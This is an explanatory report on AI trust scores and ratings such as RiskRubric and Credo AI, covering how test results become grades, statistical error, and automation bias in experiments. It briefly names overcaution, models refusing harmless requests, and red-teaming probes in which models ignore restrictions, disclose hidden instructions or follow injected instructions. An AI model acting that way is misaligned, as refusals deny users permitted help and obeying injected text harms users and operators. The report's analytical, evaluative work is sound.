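# How quantitative trust scores change deployment decisions and accountability

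## What AI trust scores are and where they enter decisions

An AI trust score is a number or grade that sums up how safe, reliable or compliant an AI system is, according to whoever issues it. Issuers include non-profits and companies that sell security or governance software. Some give letter grades from A to F and others a score out of 100, while Snyk's *New model risk scoring for AI models in Evo* (2026) introduced a single score between 0 and 1,000. Hugging Face's *Democratizing AI Safety with RiskRubric.ai* (2025) reports more than 500,000 models on the company's sharing platform, and few organisations can test even a handful of them. A score gives managers, buyers and insurers a summary of someone else's testing that they can read in seconds.

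It is less clear how the score affects the deployment decision, meaning an organisation's choice to release, buy, approve, restrict or withdraw an AI system. The organisation may learn about the risk from the score and act on it, or it may have already decided and cite the score to show that it was careful. These two uses are hard to distinguish from outside the organisation.

### Two products

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body that issues security guidance, runs RiskRubric, a rating system for AI models. *Announcing RiskRubric.ai* (Sima, 2025) introduced it in August 2025 with report cards for about 40 models. By the general release in September, it covered more than 150, according to *RiskRubric.ai Now Generally Available as the First-Ever AI Model Risk Leaderboard* (Cloud Security Alliance and Noma Security, 2025).

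An automated engine tests each model's reliability with over 1,000 prompts, partly by measuring how much the output varies when a test is repeated. It also sends at least 200 adversarial prompts designed to make the model ignore its restrictions or run hostile code. The process also includes a scan of the model's code and a review of its documentation. The results fall under six headings, which the Alliance calls pillars: transparency, reliability, security, privacy, safety and reputation. A weighted formula combines the six into a score from 0 to 100 and a grade from A to F.

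The grade is backed by evidence that a security team could use. *RiskRubric* (Reavis, 2025) describes transcripts that show where a model ignored its restrictions or disclosed its hidden instructions, along with severity-rated results from probes for personal data. At the August announcement, however, users could download only the report cards. Sima promised the detailed test logs for later, so the public received the grade before the evidence needed to check it.

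The Alliance announced a revision of RiskRubric in June 2026. Catteddu (2026), in *RiskRubric Updates*, explains that companies now deploy agents, which act through tools and memory, so rating the model alone misses much of what an attacker can reach. The new version is meant to cover both agents and MCP servers, the programs through which agents reach outside tools and data. The Alliance's press release of the same day, *CSAI Foundation Announces RiskRubric V2 as the Next Key Milestone* (2026), listed only the servers. A pillar called "excessive agency", which covers whether a system stays within its scope, replaces the reputation pillar, and the weights change accordingly. Deloitte Italy, PointGuard AI and Tumeryk will run separate test engines under the Alliance's method and must disclose when they score their own products.

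The revision also adds a confidence index based on how many of these engines contributed to a score. The count is useful, but engines that use the same method may miss the same problems. The Alliance promised the new platform for the third quarter of 2026, but no launch announcement had turned up by early December.

Credo AI, which sells AI governance software, takes a different approach with its Model Trust Scores. *Which Models Work Best for Your Enterprise AI Use Case* (Shattuck, 2025) describes two steps. The customer first excludes every model that fails a fixed requirement on security, compliance or infrastructure. The remaining models then receive scores for capability, safety, affordability and speed, plus an overall score, all specific to one use or industry. Credo AI calls all of these trust scores, so a "high trust score" could refer to a model's price or response time rather than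 its safety.

Credo AI relies on outside evaluators' tests of models instead of running its own. *Introducing Credo AI Labs* (Eisenberg, 2025) describes a collection of more than 60 sets of these evaluators' published results, covering more than 30 models. A language model reads the description of each test and rates its relevance to a given use from 1 to 5, once for capability and once for safety. The weight of the test is ((relevance − 1) / 4)², so a rating of 5 gives a weight of 1, a rating of 3 gives 0.25, and a rating of 1 excludes the test. If a model has no result on a test, the system estimates one from the results of models that performed similarly on other tests. A separate confidence score falls when much of the evidence is estimated or has little relevance to the use.

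Eisenberg writes of benchmark results, "Raw scores aren't deployment decisions." He argues that Model Trust Scores should translate them into guidance for a particular use. He calls the product a prototype and says such prototypes may become regular features or disappear. In *Where Governance Moves at the Speed of AI*, Credo AI also lists it among non-production experiments and does not guarantee that these will ship.

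The announcements describe what the two organisations offer but contain little evidence on whether the scores work. Catteddu writes that in RiskRubric's first year its grades proved useful in procurement, deployment and governance, but he gives no figures on decisions that the grades changed.

### Benchmarks, audits, gates and vendor-supplied assessments

A benchmark is a fixed set of test items with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems. One example is *AILuminate* (2025), from the industry consortium MLCommons. The evaluator tests a system with prompts from several hazard categories, calculates the percentage of responses that violate the standard, and converts that percentage into one of five grades from Poor to Excellent. Excellent requires fewer than 0.1% violating responses, while Good requires a rate between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of a reference system. Good therefore means that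 the system does about as well as the reference system, not that it meets a fixed level of safety.

In an audit, an outside party checks whether claims about a system or organisation are true. For instance, if a company claims to log every action its agents take, an auditor looks for the logs. A benchmark produces a result whether or not anyone has made a claim. Sima advertises RiskRubric's report cards as "audit-ready evidence", meaning documents a company can give to an auditor, but having them doesn't mean the company has passed an audit.

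A vendor-supplied assessment is any score, certificate or report that comes from the seller of a system or from a firm that sells assessments. PointGuard AI's *We Tested 36,500 Public MCP Servers. Two-Thirds Aren’t Safe for Enterprise Use* is one example. The company graded 36,527 servers, gave 67% of them a D or an F, and in the same post offered a gateway product that lets customers control their agents' access to them. This commercial interest does not make the grades wrong. RiskRubric is harder to classify because the Alliance is a non-profit and provides the core ratings for free, but Noma Security, which sells AI security software, built the first engine.

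A gate is a rule that lets a deployment go ahead only if a score passes a threshold. Without a gate, people may weigh the score or ignore it. Hugging Face suggests a gate for RiskRubric scores, with a minimum such as 75 for procurement or deployment. In September 2025 the scores ranged from 47 to 94 with a median of 81, so more than half of the rated models would have passed.

### Where a score can matter

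The developer of a system makes the first decision, which is whether to release it. Many leading developers have published safety frameworks that describe how they manage catastrophic risks. When a framework ties release to a test result, the developer is setting its own condition for release. Outsiders have begun to score the frameworks themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scored twelve of them against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The results ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. These percentages measure written commitments, so a company with a weak framework could still have a well-behaved model, or the reverse.

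Scores next enter decisions at the purchase stage, where a procurement team can use them to exclude suppliers, rank the rest, or skip a second review of a supplier it already knows. Credo AI promotes a vendor registry partly for this last use, saying that once a company has chosen a supplier, the stored risk information allows "swift approval of additional use cases". This is convenient, but a second use may carry quite different risks from the first.

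Someone at the buying company must also approve each use. In Reavis's example, a developer wants to put a new model into a customer chatbot. The security team uses the scorecard to check that the model meets baseline thresholds for reliability and privacy, then chooses safeguards for its weaknesses. The team adds monitoring if the transparency score is low, and checks user input more strictly if the model is vulnerable to injected instructions. The pillar scores are more useful here than the overall grade because the team can use them to identify what to change.

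Insurers use scores and certificates to set terms, and unlike the other users, they pay if an assessment was too favorable. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) offers liability cover for AI agents and certifies vendors against its own standard, AIUC-1. Fortune (2025) reports that its chief executive likens the standard to SOC 2, the security certificate that young software firms use to reassure corporate customers. The company told Reinsurance News that audit results directly determine the cost and availability of cover, with better terms for safer systems. The voice-AI firm ElevenLabs has insured its agents through this certification, according to InsurTech Insights' *ElevenLabs Secures AI Agent Insurance with AIUC-1 Certification*.

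Regulators are the last group, and the Alliance's *RiskRubric Overview* (2025) names them among the intended readers of its ratings. *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence* (2026) presents a dashboard built for the Code of Practice under the European Union's AI Act, with fifteen grade bands from F- to A+. Users can trace a grade back to its benchmarks. They can also change how much a model's capability counts towards its risk, which can substantially change the models' ranking, so an official who relies on a grade needs to know which setting produced it.

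### Three tests for telling information from laundering

Sellers pitch the same score as a way to choose a model and as a way to reassure others about the choice. At RiskRubric's release, Niv Braun, the chief executive of Noma Security, described the challenges of building security into the choice of a model and communicating AI risks confidently to stakeholders. Sima promises "assured model approvals", which give leadership and customers confidence that each model in use is backed by a rating. Explaining a decision to the people it affects is legitimate, but a score that provides only an explanation is a problem. Risk laundering means using a score to justify a decision, or to shift responsibility for it, without learning more about the risk. Three questions help to detect it.

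If a company would have deployed a system whatever its trust score, the score played no part in the decision, however good the testing behind it. Nobody can observe what the company would have done with a different score, so the evidence has to be indirect. It includes whether the company set its threshold before seeing the result, whether it has ever rejected a system, and what it did with systems that fell just short. A record of only approvals proves little by itself, because a strict threshold may deter people from submitting weak systems. A score can also change a decision without blocking deployment, as in Reavis's example, where the chatbot is deployed with more monitoring than it would otherwise have had.

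Does the score shift the probability of harm? This one has an exact form, in Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of something after new evidence arrives. Suppose that 10% of systems are unsafe, in the sense that they would cause serious harm in use, and that 95% of safe systems and 80% of unsafe ones pass an assessment. (The figures are invented for illustration.) Out of 1,000 systems, 900 are safe and 855 of those pass. Of the 100 unsafe systems, 80 pass as well. Then:

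P(unsafe | pass) = 80 / (80 + 855) = 80 / 935 ≈ 8.6%

P(unsafe | fail) = 20 / (20 + 45) = 20 / 65 ≈ 31%

A pass lowers the risk only from 10% to about 8.6%, while a fail roughly triples it. This is because an unsafe system is four times as likely to fail as a safe one (0.20 / 0.05), but still 0.84 times as likely to pass (0.80 / 0.95), so a pass barely distinguishes the two. If the assessor could cut the pass rate of unsafe systems from 80% to 20% while still passing 95% of safe ones, a pass would lower the risk to about 2.3%. A buyer therefore most needs to know what share of unsafe systems get a certificate. The announcements that introduced the Alliance's and Credo AI's scores don't include this rate.

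The calculation also shows why an informative score may not change a decision. A company willing to accept a 40% chance that a system is unsafe would deploy it whether it passed or failed, and one that tolerates only 5% would refuse either way. When the only choice is whether to deploy, the assessment affects the decision only if the company's limit lies between 8.6% and 31%.

A score's effect also depends on what the decision-maker already knew. Credo AI bases its scores on published results, so a team that had studied those results gains a convenient ordering of them but no new observation of the model. The same score could considerably change the estimate of a team that had read none of them.

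Even when a score is accurate and a gate stops bad systems, there can be no named person who answers for the outcome. The assessor did not choose the use, the developer did not set the threshold, and the employee who approved the deployment only applied the rule. To answer for the outcome, a person needs the authority to refuse a system that has passed and must be able to justify relying on the score in that case. Reavis assigns the checks on the chatbot to "security teams" but does not say who signs off. If the chatbot later discloses a customer's records, someone at the company should have to explain why it was in use, and its B grade should not be a sufficient explanation.

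## How test results are turned into one number

An assessor produces a score in five steps: choosing the test items, scoring the answers, averaging the scores within each category, weighting the categories, and converting the total into a grade. Each step involves a judgement that the final result doesn't show. Every summary leaves something out, so this is not a fault in itself, but a buyer who sees only "82" or "B" cannot tell how much the result depended on those judgements.

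### Choosing the items and scoring the answers

Assessors mostly test for failures they already know about. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and sorted them by the kind of risk each could find. It classed 170 (81%) as tests of known risks with fixed triggers, such as prompts that have worked against other models. Another 33 search for new variants of known risks, for instance by altering prompts automatically. Only two look for failures that nobody had anticipated. In 68% of the benchmarks the model answers a single message, but users hold long conversations and agents take many steps. A high score on a single-message test with fixed prompts means that the model resisted those prompts when each was sent on its own.

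The assessor then marks each answer. In 79% of the benchmarks, the main mark is pass or fail, so an insult and a working recipe for poison could each count as one failure. Only 36 benchmarks distinguish levels of severity, and only 14 of those justify the levels with earlier research, industry standards or usage policies.

A failure rate is also only one part of a risk estimate. Yu and colleagues estimate what copyright failures might cost a medium-sized platform. They multiply the benchmark's failure rate of 0.6% by the share of queries that try to provoke the failure (about 1%), the share of infringements that lead to litigation (about 0.2%), 3.6 million queries a year and average damages of $31,591. The result is on the order of $10,000 a year, and a larger platform or higher damages would raise it a hundredfold or more. The inputs are rough and the estimate is only an illustration, but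 four of its five factors describe the deployment and are missing from a score for the model alone.

Someone must also decide what counts as a failure, and people disagree about that. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of safety benchmarks. One, who works on mental health, said that even clinical psychiatrists struggled to agree on which answers were harmful. He needed training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of labelling to reach acceptable agreement. Some developers saw disagreement as a defect to remove, while others saw it as information, because safety is partly subjective and people from different cultures object to different stereotypes.

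Five interviews are too few to show how common either view is, but the choice between them affects the score. If a developer drops the items that labellers disagreed on, the benchmark no longer tests borderline cases. Keeping the majority's label gives the minority's objection no weight, yet the resulting score looks just as certain as if those items had been dropped.

Many assessors now use a language model as the judge. This saves labour, but the model's judgements can still differ from an expert's. Yu and colleagues built a small benchmark on conversations with American teenagers about mental health, and compared their automated judge with an expert on 30 items. The two agreed exactly on 77% of them. With so few items, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be from about 60% to almost 90%.

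### Whether the tests measure what their names promise

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the thing it is named after. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) checked the construct validity of AI benchmarks by running 53 models on 56 of them and comparing the rankings. Two benchmarks that both measure bias should rank the models similarly, and their rankings should be closer to each other than to those from a reasoning test. The team excluded eight benchmarks that barely separated the models or gave unreliable rankings, and analysed the other 48.

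Safety benchmarks with the same label often ranked models differently. Among tests of refusal, bias and detecting unsafe content, the correlations between rankings were frequently close to zero or negative. A company that chose a model using one bias test might therefore have chosen a different model using another.

A shared format sometimes predicted agreement between two benchmarks more strongly than a shared concept did. Desai and colleagues divided the benchmarks for reasoning, comprehension and refusal into three formats: multiple choice, free answers matched to a key, and free answers graded by a language model. In a regression that predicted how closely two benchmarks agreed, a shared format had a coefficient of 0.275 and a shared concept 0.138. When the team reduced the formats to two, graded by a language model or not, the format coefficient rose to 0.526 and a shared concept no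 longer predicted agreement.

Calling BBQ, a widely used benchmark, a test of bias can be misleading because its accuracy score also depends on how well a model reasons. One item states that Maria and John often go to the gym together and asks who is strong. The correct answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A biased model may answer "John", but so may a model that reasons badly. Models' rankings by BBQ accuracy resembled their rankings on reasoning tests more than their rankings on other bias tests. Companies often report this accuracy score as their only bias result when they release a commercial model.

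The weak correlations do not prove that the tests are bad, because bias in hiring advice and the use of slurs may be separate problems. Desai and colleagues themselves say that safety concepts may have several dimensions. If they do, the assessor needs a reason for averaging those dimensions into one figure. Credo AI's scores have a related problem, because a language model sets the weight of each test based on its description. A test described as measuring bias could get full weight in a safety score even if its results mostly reflect reasoning ability.

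### Averages and sampling error

Two models with opposite faults can also get the same average. Desai and colleagues found that models that score well on refusing harmful requests tend to score badly on tests of over-refusal, which check whether a model refuses harmless requests. Suppose one model handles 95% of harmful requests and 60% of harmless ones correctly, while another handles 60% of harmful requests and 95% of harmless ones correctly. Both average 77.5%, although the first would frustrate customers and the second would help attackers.

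The average may also leave out the property that matters. *Partial Evidence Bench* (Tallam, 2026) tests agents that are allowed to see only some of a company's documents. One scripted program answers from the documents it can see without mentioning that others are missing. Another gives the same answers but adds a warning. On tasks about checking a company before buying it, both score 0.583 for correct answers. But whenever important evidence is missing, the program without warnings gives an answer that looks complete, and the other never does. Tallam reports four measures separately so that this fault is visible even when the answer score is good.

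Then there is chance. Test items are a sample of everything a user might ask, so another set of the same size would give a somewhat different result. If a system passes 95% of 200 items, the standard error (the typical size of this variation) is:

√(0.95 × 0.05 / 200) ≈ 0.0154

The usual 95% margin of error is 1.96 times the standard error, or about 3 percentage points either way. The true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from 92% to 98%, so the failure rate could be anywhere from 2% to 8%, a fourfold difference.

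*Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends printing the standard error beside every score. It also shows that the simple formula can make this error too small, because it treats items as independent. Assessors often write several questions about one passage or several prompts from one template, and a model that fails one is likely to fail the others. Allowing for such clusters in two popular benchmarks made some standard errors more than three times as large. An increase of that size would widen the margin of 3 points to 9.

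The formula is also unreliable on small tests. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against relying on the central limit theorem (CLT), the result behind the formula, with fewer than a few hundred items. If a system passes all 200 items on a test, the formula gives a margin of zero, but a system that fails 1.5% of the time would also pass all 200 in about one attempt out of 20. Showing with 95% confidence that a system violates a standard less than 0.1% of the time, the limit for AILuminate's top grade, would take about 3,000 prompts without a violation.

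These margins cover only the random variation in which items were sampled. If the test uses the wrong kind of items, adding more of them makes the estimate more stable, but the test still measures the wrong thing.

False precision means stating a quantity more exactly than the evidence supports. Snyk's score, which runs from 0 to 1,000, combines the success rate of attacks with the damage a successful attack could do. If 5% of 200 attacks succeeded, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points, which corresponds to 30 points on a thousand-point scale. Uncertainty about the damage would add to that margin. A buyer would then have no reason to prefer a score of 725 to one of 712.

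### Weighting the categories

RiskRubric publishes its weights, so anyone can work out how they affect the total. The table applies the old and new weights, as Catteddu gives them, to an invented system. It assumes that the total is a plain weighted average and ignores the adjustments the new version will make for different types of service.

| Pillar | Score | Old weight | New weight |
|---|---|---|---|
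| Transparency | 60 | 15% | 16% |
| Reliability | 90 | 20% | 16% |
| Security | 90 | 25% | 20% |
| Privacy | 90 | 20% | 16% |
| Safety | 70 | 15% | 16% |
| Reputation | 95 | 5% | 0% |
| Excessive agency | 50 | 0% | 16% |
| **Total** | | **82.75** | **75.6** |

The system loses about seven points even though it hasn't changed. Nearly all the loss comes from the new pillar's low score. If the system had scored 95 on excessive agency, as it did on reputation, its new total would be 82.8. The revision may well be an improvement because, as Catteddu explains, the reputation pillar mixed up a vendor's track record with the behaviour of its model. But a buyer who compares last year's 83 with this year's 76 would wrongly conclude that the system had become worse.

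The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), used in computer security, rates the severity of software flaws from 0 to 10, and its designers have revised the formula several times. In *When Cyber Scoring Systems Diverge*, Hellsten, Herttuainen and colleagues (2026) scored the same 113 flaws under two versions. The average was 6.37 under version 2 and 7.55 under version 3. Scores of 7.0 and above count as "High", so the change of formula moved the average score from "Medium" to "High".

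A weighted average also lets high scores make up for low ones. A system that scores 20 on security and 95 on everything else gets a total of 80 under the new weights, which would clear the minimum of 75 that Hugging Face suggests. Under the old weights it would have scored 76.25, so the revision raises this insecure system's score.

Other formulas treat the weakness more severely. A weighted geometric mean raises each score to the power of its weight and multiplies the results:

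20^0.20 × 95^0.80 ≈ 70

This system would fail the gate of 75. If the assessor takes the minimum instead, the score is 20. The right formula depends on whether strength in one area can compensate for weakness in another. Good documentation will not stop an attacker who has found a way in, which is a reason not to use the plain average. But the minimum gives the same 20 to a system that is poor at everything, and it depends on a single measurement, which may be noisy. A compromise is to set a floor for each pillar and average the scores only for systems that clear every floor. Credo AI's first step similarly excludes any model that fails a fixed requirement.

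Sampling error in the pillar scores also affects the total. If each pillar score in the table had an independent margin of error of 3 points, the new total would have a margin of about 1.2 points. The system's 75.6 could be anywhere from 74.4 to 76.8, so chance would partly determine whether it passes a gate of 75.

### Grades and risk matrices

Dividing total scores into grades can give very different systems the same grade. AILuminate's "Good" band is so wide that one system in it may break the rules three times as often as another. Systems with nearly identical scores also get different grades if they fall on opposite sides of a band's edge.

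The best-known criticism of such categories concerns risk matrices, tables that assign a priority such as low, medium or high by combining ratings of how often something happens and how bad it would be. Many national and international standards recommend them. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) examined their mathematical properties and found that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small share of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, for example less than 10%. A matrix can give the same rating to risks of very different size, and can even rank a smaller risk above a larger one.

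The reversal is easiest to see when severe events are rare and mild ones are common. In this example, frequency and severity each run from 0 to 1, risk is their product, and frequency always equals 0.75 minus severity. The matrix rates frequency and severity as high if they are above 0.5 and low otherwise. It labels a hazard "low" if both ratings are low and "medium" if one is high. A hazard with severity 0.1 has frequency 0.65, so the matrix labels it medium, but its risk is only 0.065. A hazard with severity 0.4 has frequency 0.35, so the matrix labels it low, although its risk is 0.14. Every medium hazard in this example carries less risk than every low one, so following the matrix would give worse results than choosing at random.

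Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu tested a risk matrix on twelve infections that can spread through blood transfusions in Canada (*Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, 2015). More severe infections tended to be rarer, with a correlation of −0.81. The matrix still put the real infections in a sensible order, although risks within its "low" category differed by a factor of about 1,000. It ranked a smaller risk above a larger one only after the researchers added invented infections that followed the same overall pattern. They concluded that people should understand this flaw and use a matrix to inform decisions, not to drive them. The test was a mild one, because the researchers assigned the severity values by judgement and had few hazards in the middle of the range.

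AI failures also seem likely to be less harmful the more common they are. Wrong or rude answers are common and usually do little harm, while serious help with a crime is rare but could do great harm. An assessor who sorts frequency and harm into "low" and "high" before combining them can therefore rank a smaller risk above a larger one. Multiplying actual estimates of frequency and harm avoids this error.

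### How far raters disagree

If scores were accurate, different raters would give similar ones. ESG ratings grade companies on environmental, social and governance matters. According to MIT Sloan, an early version of the best-known study comparing these ratings found an average correlation of 0.61 between five agencies, where 1 would mean perfect agreement.

*Aggregate Confusion* (Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon, 2022) examines why six agencies disagree. Agencies may count different topics (scope), use different indicators for the same topic (measurement), or give the topics different importance (weight). As an example of a measurement difference, one agency might check whether a company has a code of conduct, while another might count incidents. The paper attributes 56% of the divergence to measurement, 38% to scope and only 6% to weight.

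If AI ratings behave similarly, publishing the weights addresses the smallest part of the problem. The invented system in the table illustrates this, because a change of scope lowered its score. A buyer would learn more from the test items and marking rules than from the weights.

The study also found a rater effect, in which an agency's overall opinion of a company influenced the scores it gave that company in particular categories. Six category scores from one rater may therefore provide less evidence than six independent observations. Automated testing could have a similar problem if a single judge model scores several pillars and gives higher scores to a certain style of answer.

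Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) report that ESG scores contain some signal, especially about stock returns, even though agencies' ratings disagree. They oppose making all agencies use one standard, since that would entrench an imperfect measure and make it easier for companies to manipulate.

Even people who apply the same CVSS formula rate flaws differently. For *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies* (2023), Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues asked 196 professional CVSS users to rate common types of flaw. One part of the rating, called Scope, records whether a flaw in one component can affect others. On each of the five flaws for which the researchers analysed Scope, about 60% of users chose one answer and 40% the other. This choice can change a flaw's severity rating. For example, a flaw might let attackers do limited damage to the secrecy and integrity of data over a network, without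 a password or any action by a user. Under version 3 of the formula, it scores 6.5, or Medium, if its scope is "unchanged" and 7.2, or High, if it is "changed".

Nine months later, 59 of the users rated two of the same flaws again, and 68% of them changed at least one severity level. About 35% to 55% of the ratings changed, depending on the flaw. Years of experience did not affect how well people applied the official rules. Consulting the documentation helped, but about 30% had never read it.

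Some users worked backwards, choosing answers to get a score that matched a judgement they had already made. One admitted to picking a plainly wrong answer because it produced the low score that seemed appropriate. Another described CVSS as a "veneer of objectivity used to justify whatever subjective opinion the scorer brings with them". The same user also compared CVSS to democracy, as the worst system except for all the others, and most of the users still found it useful.

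Scores sometimes disagree because they measure different things. *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) applied four scoring systems to 600 flaws in Microsoft products, and only five flaws appeared in the top 100 of all four. One of the systems, CVSS, rates severity, while another, the Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS), estimates the chance that attackers will use a flaw within 30 days. A severe flaw can be unlikely to attract attackers, so the two scores may both be right. It is risky to treat either score as a complete measure of risk, and the same problem arises with AI scores that are all called "trust".

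### What a confidence index can show

RiskRubric's planned confidence index can show a buyer that a result does not rest on one company's software, so a bug in a single engine is less likely to explain it. Catteddu does not give the formula, but an index based only on the number of engines would ignore how closely they agree. Scores of 74, 75 and 76 from three engines have the same average as scores of 50, 80 and 95, but the second set should worry a buyer much more.

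The count is also silent on whether the engines make the same mistakes. If each of k engines has an error of typical size σ, and the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the error of their average has the size:

σ × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / k)

Averaging three engines cuts the error by 42% if their errors are unrelated, but by only 7% if their errors have a correlation of 0.8. At that correlation, adding more engines could never cut the error by more than about 11%. Underestimating correlations did great damage in credit ratings before 2008.

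The engines' errors are likely to be correlated, because all the engines follow the Alliance's method. PointGuard AI, which runs one of them, also helped define how the pillars apply to MCP servers. The Alliance requires each engine to give stable results when it repeats a test. This guards against random variation, but not against mistakes that an engine makes consistently. The spread between the engines' scores, together with a list of the tests they share, would be more informative than the number of engines.

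### Simple rules against expert judgement

Even if all these criticisms are right, a defender of trust scores can argue that deciding without a score is worse. Without one, a procurement team relies on a sales presentation, the vendor's reputation and its own impressions. Psychologists have compared simple formulas with such expert impressions for decades, and the formulas have done well.

The American psychologist Paul Meehl started the debate with *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which reviewed about twenty studies of forecasts such as whether a patient would recover or a prisoner would reoffend. In nearly all of them, a statistical rule did as well as the experts or better. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (2000), by William Grove and colleagues, combined 136 studies from medicine and psychology. The rules were about 10% more accurate on average, and experts did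 substantially better in only 6% to 16% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

In *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* (1979), Robyn Dawes showed that formulas often beat experts even when they weight every factor equally. In one of his examples, a university admissions committee's ratings of graduate applicants had a correlation of 0.19 with the faculty's later opinion of the students. An equally weighted sum of three facts about each applicant, such as test scores and earlier grades, reached 0.48. Dawes argued that people are good at choosing which facts matter but bad at combining them. A formula at least combines the same facts in the same way every time.

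This research supports part of RiskRubric's design. The 16% weight for privacy need not be exactly right, as long as a better score on each pillar indicates a more trustworthy system. Dawes's result also requires that strengths and weaknesses really do add up. The BBQ example casts doubt on the first condition for some tests, and the system with 20 on security shows how the second can fail. The researchers knew how the patients and students had turned out, so they could count the errors on both sides. The makers of trust scores have not published a comparable check against later incidents.

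Scores for software flaws can be partly checked against real attacks, because the US government keeps a list of flaws that attackers have exploited. Koscinski and colleagues found that CVSS tended to give high scores to flaws that later appeared on this list. However, it placed more than half of all 600 flaws in its top three bands, so a high score did little to help a company choose which flaws to fix first. EPSS, which is trained on records of actual attacks, had given fewer than 20% of the exploited flaws a probability above 50% beforehand. Its probabilities could still be accurate, since most rare events look unlikely in advance, but a company that waited for a score above 50% would have missed most of the exploited flaws.

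Neither result shows how security staff would have done without a score. To test this for AI, researchers could ask experienced staff to rank a group of systems without seeing their grades, then compare both the staff's ranking and the grades with the following year's incidents. They would have to adjust for how much people use each system, because a popular system will have more incidents than a less popular one with the same failure rate.

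## How people respond to a score in experiments

Experiments have found that people sometimes follow a generally accurate score when it is wrong, which does harm, and sometimes ignore it when it is right, so it does no good. Few of these experiments tested trust scores for AI systems, so most of the evidence comes from students in flight simulators, online volunteers, military officers and doctors reading scans.

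### Relying on an output that is wrong

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated output without enough checking, even when other evidence contradicts it. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, someone acts on a wrong output. For example, a procurement team might buy a model with an A grade even though the model did badly in the team's own trial. In an omission error, someone overlooks a problem because the system did not flag it. The same team might never test whether the model leaks customer data, because the report card lists no privacy weakness.

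*Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment that measured both errors. Eighty students flew simulated aircraft by following a moving target with a joystick while watching a map and several gauges. Half had a computer aid that announced events and told them how to respond. These students knew that the aid could fail and that the map and gauges could not. Over 100 events, the aid stayed silent on six and gave a wrong instruction on another six.

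Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it did not flag, compared with 0.18 for students without it. Those with the aid also followed an average of 3.92 of its six wrong instructions, although the correct information was on the same screen, and almost a quarter followed all six.

They still did better overall, with 88.7 correct responses against 83.7. Skitka's averages make it possible to separate what the aid added from what it cost. It added about 11 correct responses on the 88 events where it worked, and cost about 6 on the 12 where it failed:

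gain per correct prompt = (83.03 − 71.85) / 88 ≈ 0.13

loss per failure = (11.83 − 5.64) / 12 ≈ 0.52

Each failure therefore did about four times as much harm as a correct prompt did good. If the students had behaved the same way at any failure rate, the aid would have stopped helping once it failed on about 20% of events. This calculation treats every event as equally important. For a company choosing AI systems, one missed danger can outweigh many correct warnings, so the company could tolerate fewer failures.

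The students underestimated the aid's reliability, guessing on average that it announced about 81% of events when it announced 94%, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. Asking people how much they trust a system may therefore reveal little about how much they rely on it. Students who said that the aid let them hand over responsibility for the map and gauges tended to make more errors, with correlations of 0.44 for omissions and 0.66 for commissions. The correlations cannot show whether this feeling caused the errors, but they suggest that some people stop checking because they no longer see checking as their job.

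*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), a research review by Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey, found automation bias in both novices and experts, and in teams as well as individuals. The review also examined complacency, a related failure to monitor a system. Complacency arises when several tasks compete for a person's attention, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. A team reviewing dozens of suppliers faces similar demands on its attention.

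*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch et al., 2023) tested how 27 radiologists responded to an output much like a score. The radiologists rated breast scans on a standard scale of how suspicious they looked, and saw a suggested rating that supposedly came from an AI system. The researchers deliberately made 12 of the 40 suggestions wrong. Radiologists at every level of experience chose the correct rating about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right. When it was wrong, the least experienced were correct on 20% of scans and the most experienced on 45%.

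An AI system can cause errors through automation bias and still be worth using. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes a 2023 experiment in which 40 clinicians looked for torn ligaments in knee scans. AI assistance raised their accuracy from 87.2% to 96.4%, though automation bias accounted for almost half of the remaining mistakes.

### When people reject an algorithm and when they prefer it

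Some experiments found that people rely on algorithms too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reported five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played a business school's admissions officer and used eight facts about each past student to predict how well that student had done. A statistical model made the same predictions. Before the main task, some participants saw the model's results on 15 students, some saw their own, some saw both and some saw neither. They then chose whether the model's predictions or their own would determine a bonus of up to $10.

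In all five studies by Dietvorst and his co-authors, the model was more accurate than the human forecasters. Yet people who had seen the model forecast were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even if they had just seen it do better than a person. The researchers' explanation is that people lose confidence in a model more quickly than in a human after seeing both make the same mistake.

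*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, and that the size of the allowed adjustment hardly mattered. An organisation may therefore get more people to use a score by allowing overrides, which are human decisions that depart from the score. But people may be satisfied with a right to make small changes even if it doesn't let them correct a large mistake.

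*Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found the opposite preference. Participants made estimates, such as how popular a song would become, and then received advice. They gave the advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm than when they believed it came from a person. This preference weakened when they had to choose between an algorithm's estimate and their own. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave algorithmic advice less weight than lay people did, which made their estimates less accurate.

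Differences between the experiments explain much of the disagreement. Dietvorst's participants had seen the model make mistakes, and most of them were deciding whether it should replace their own judgement. Logg's participants had seen no mistakes, and the alternative was usually a stranger's advice. The students in the flight simulator were busy, and checking the aid took attention from their other tasks.

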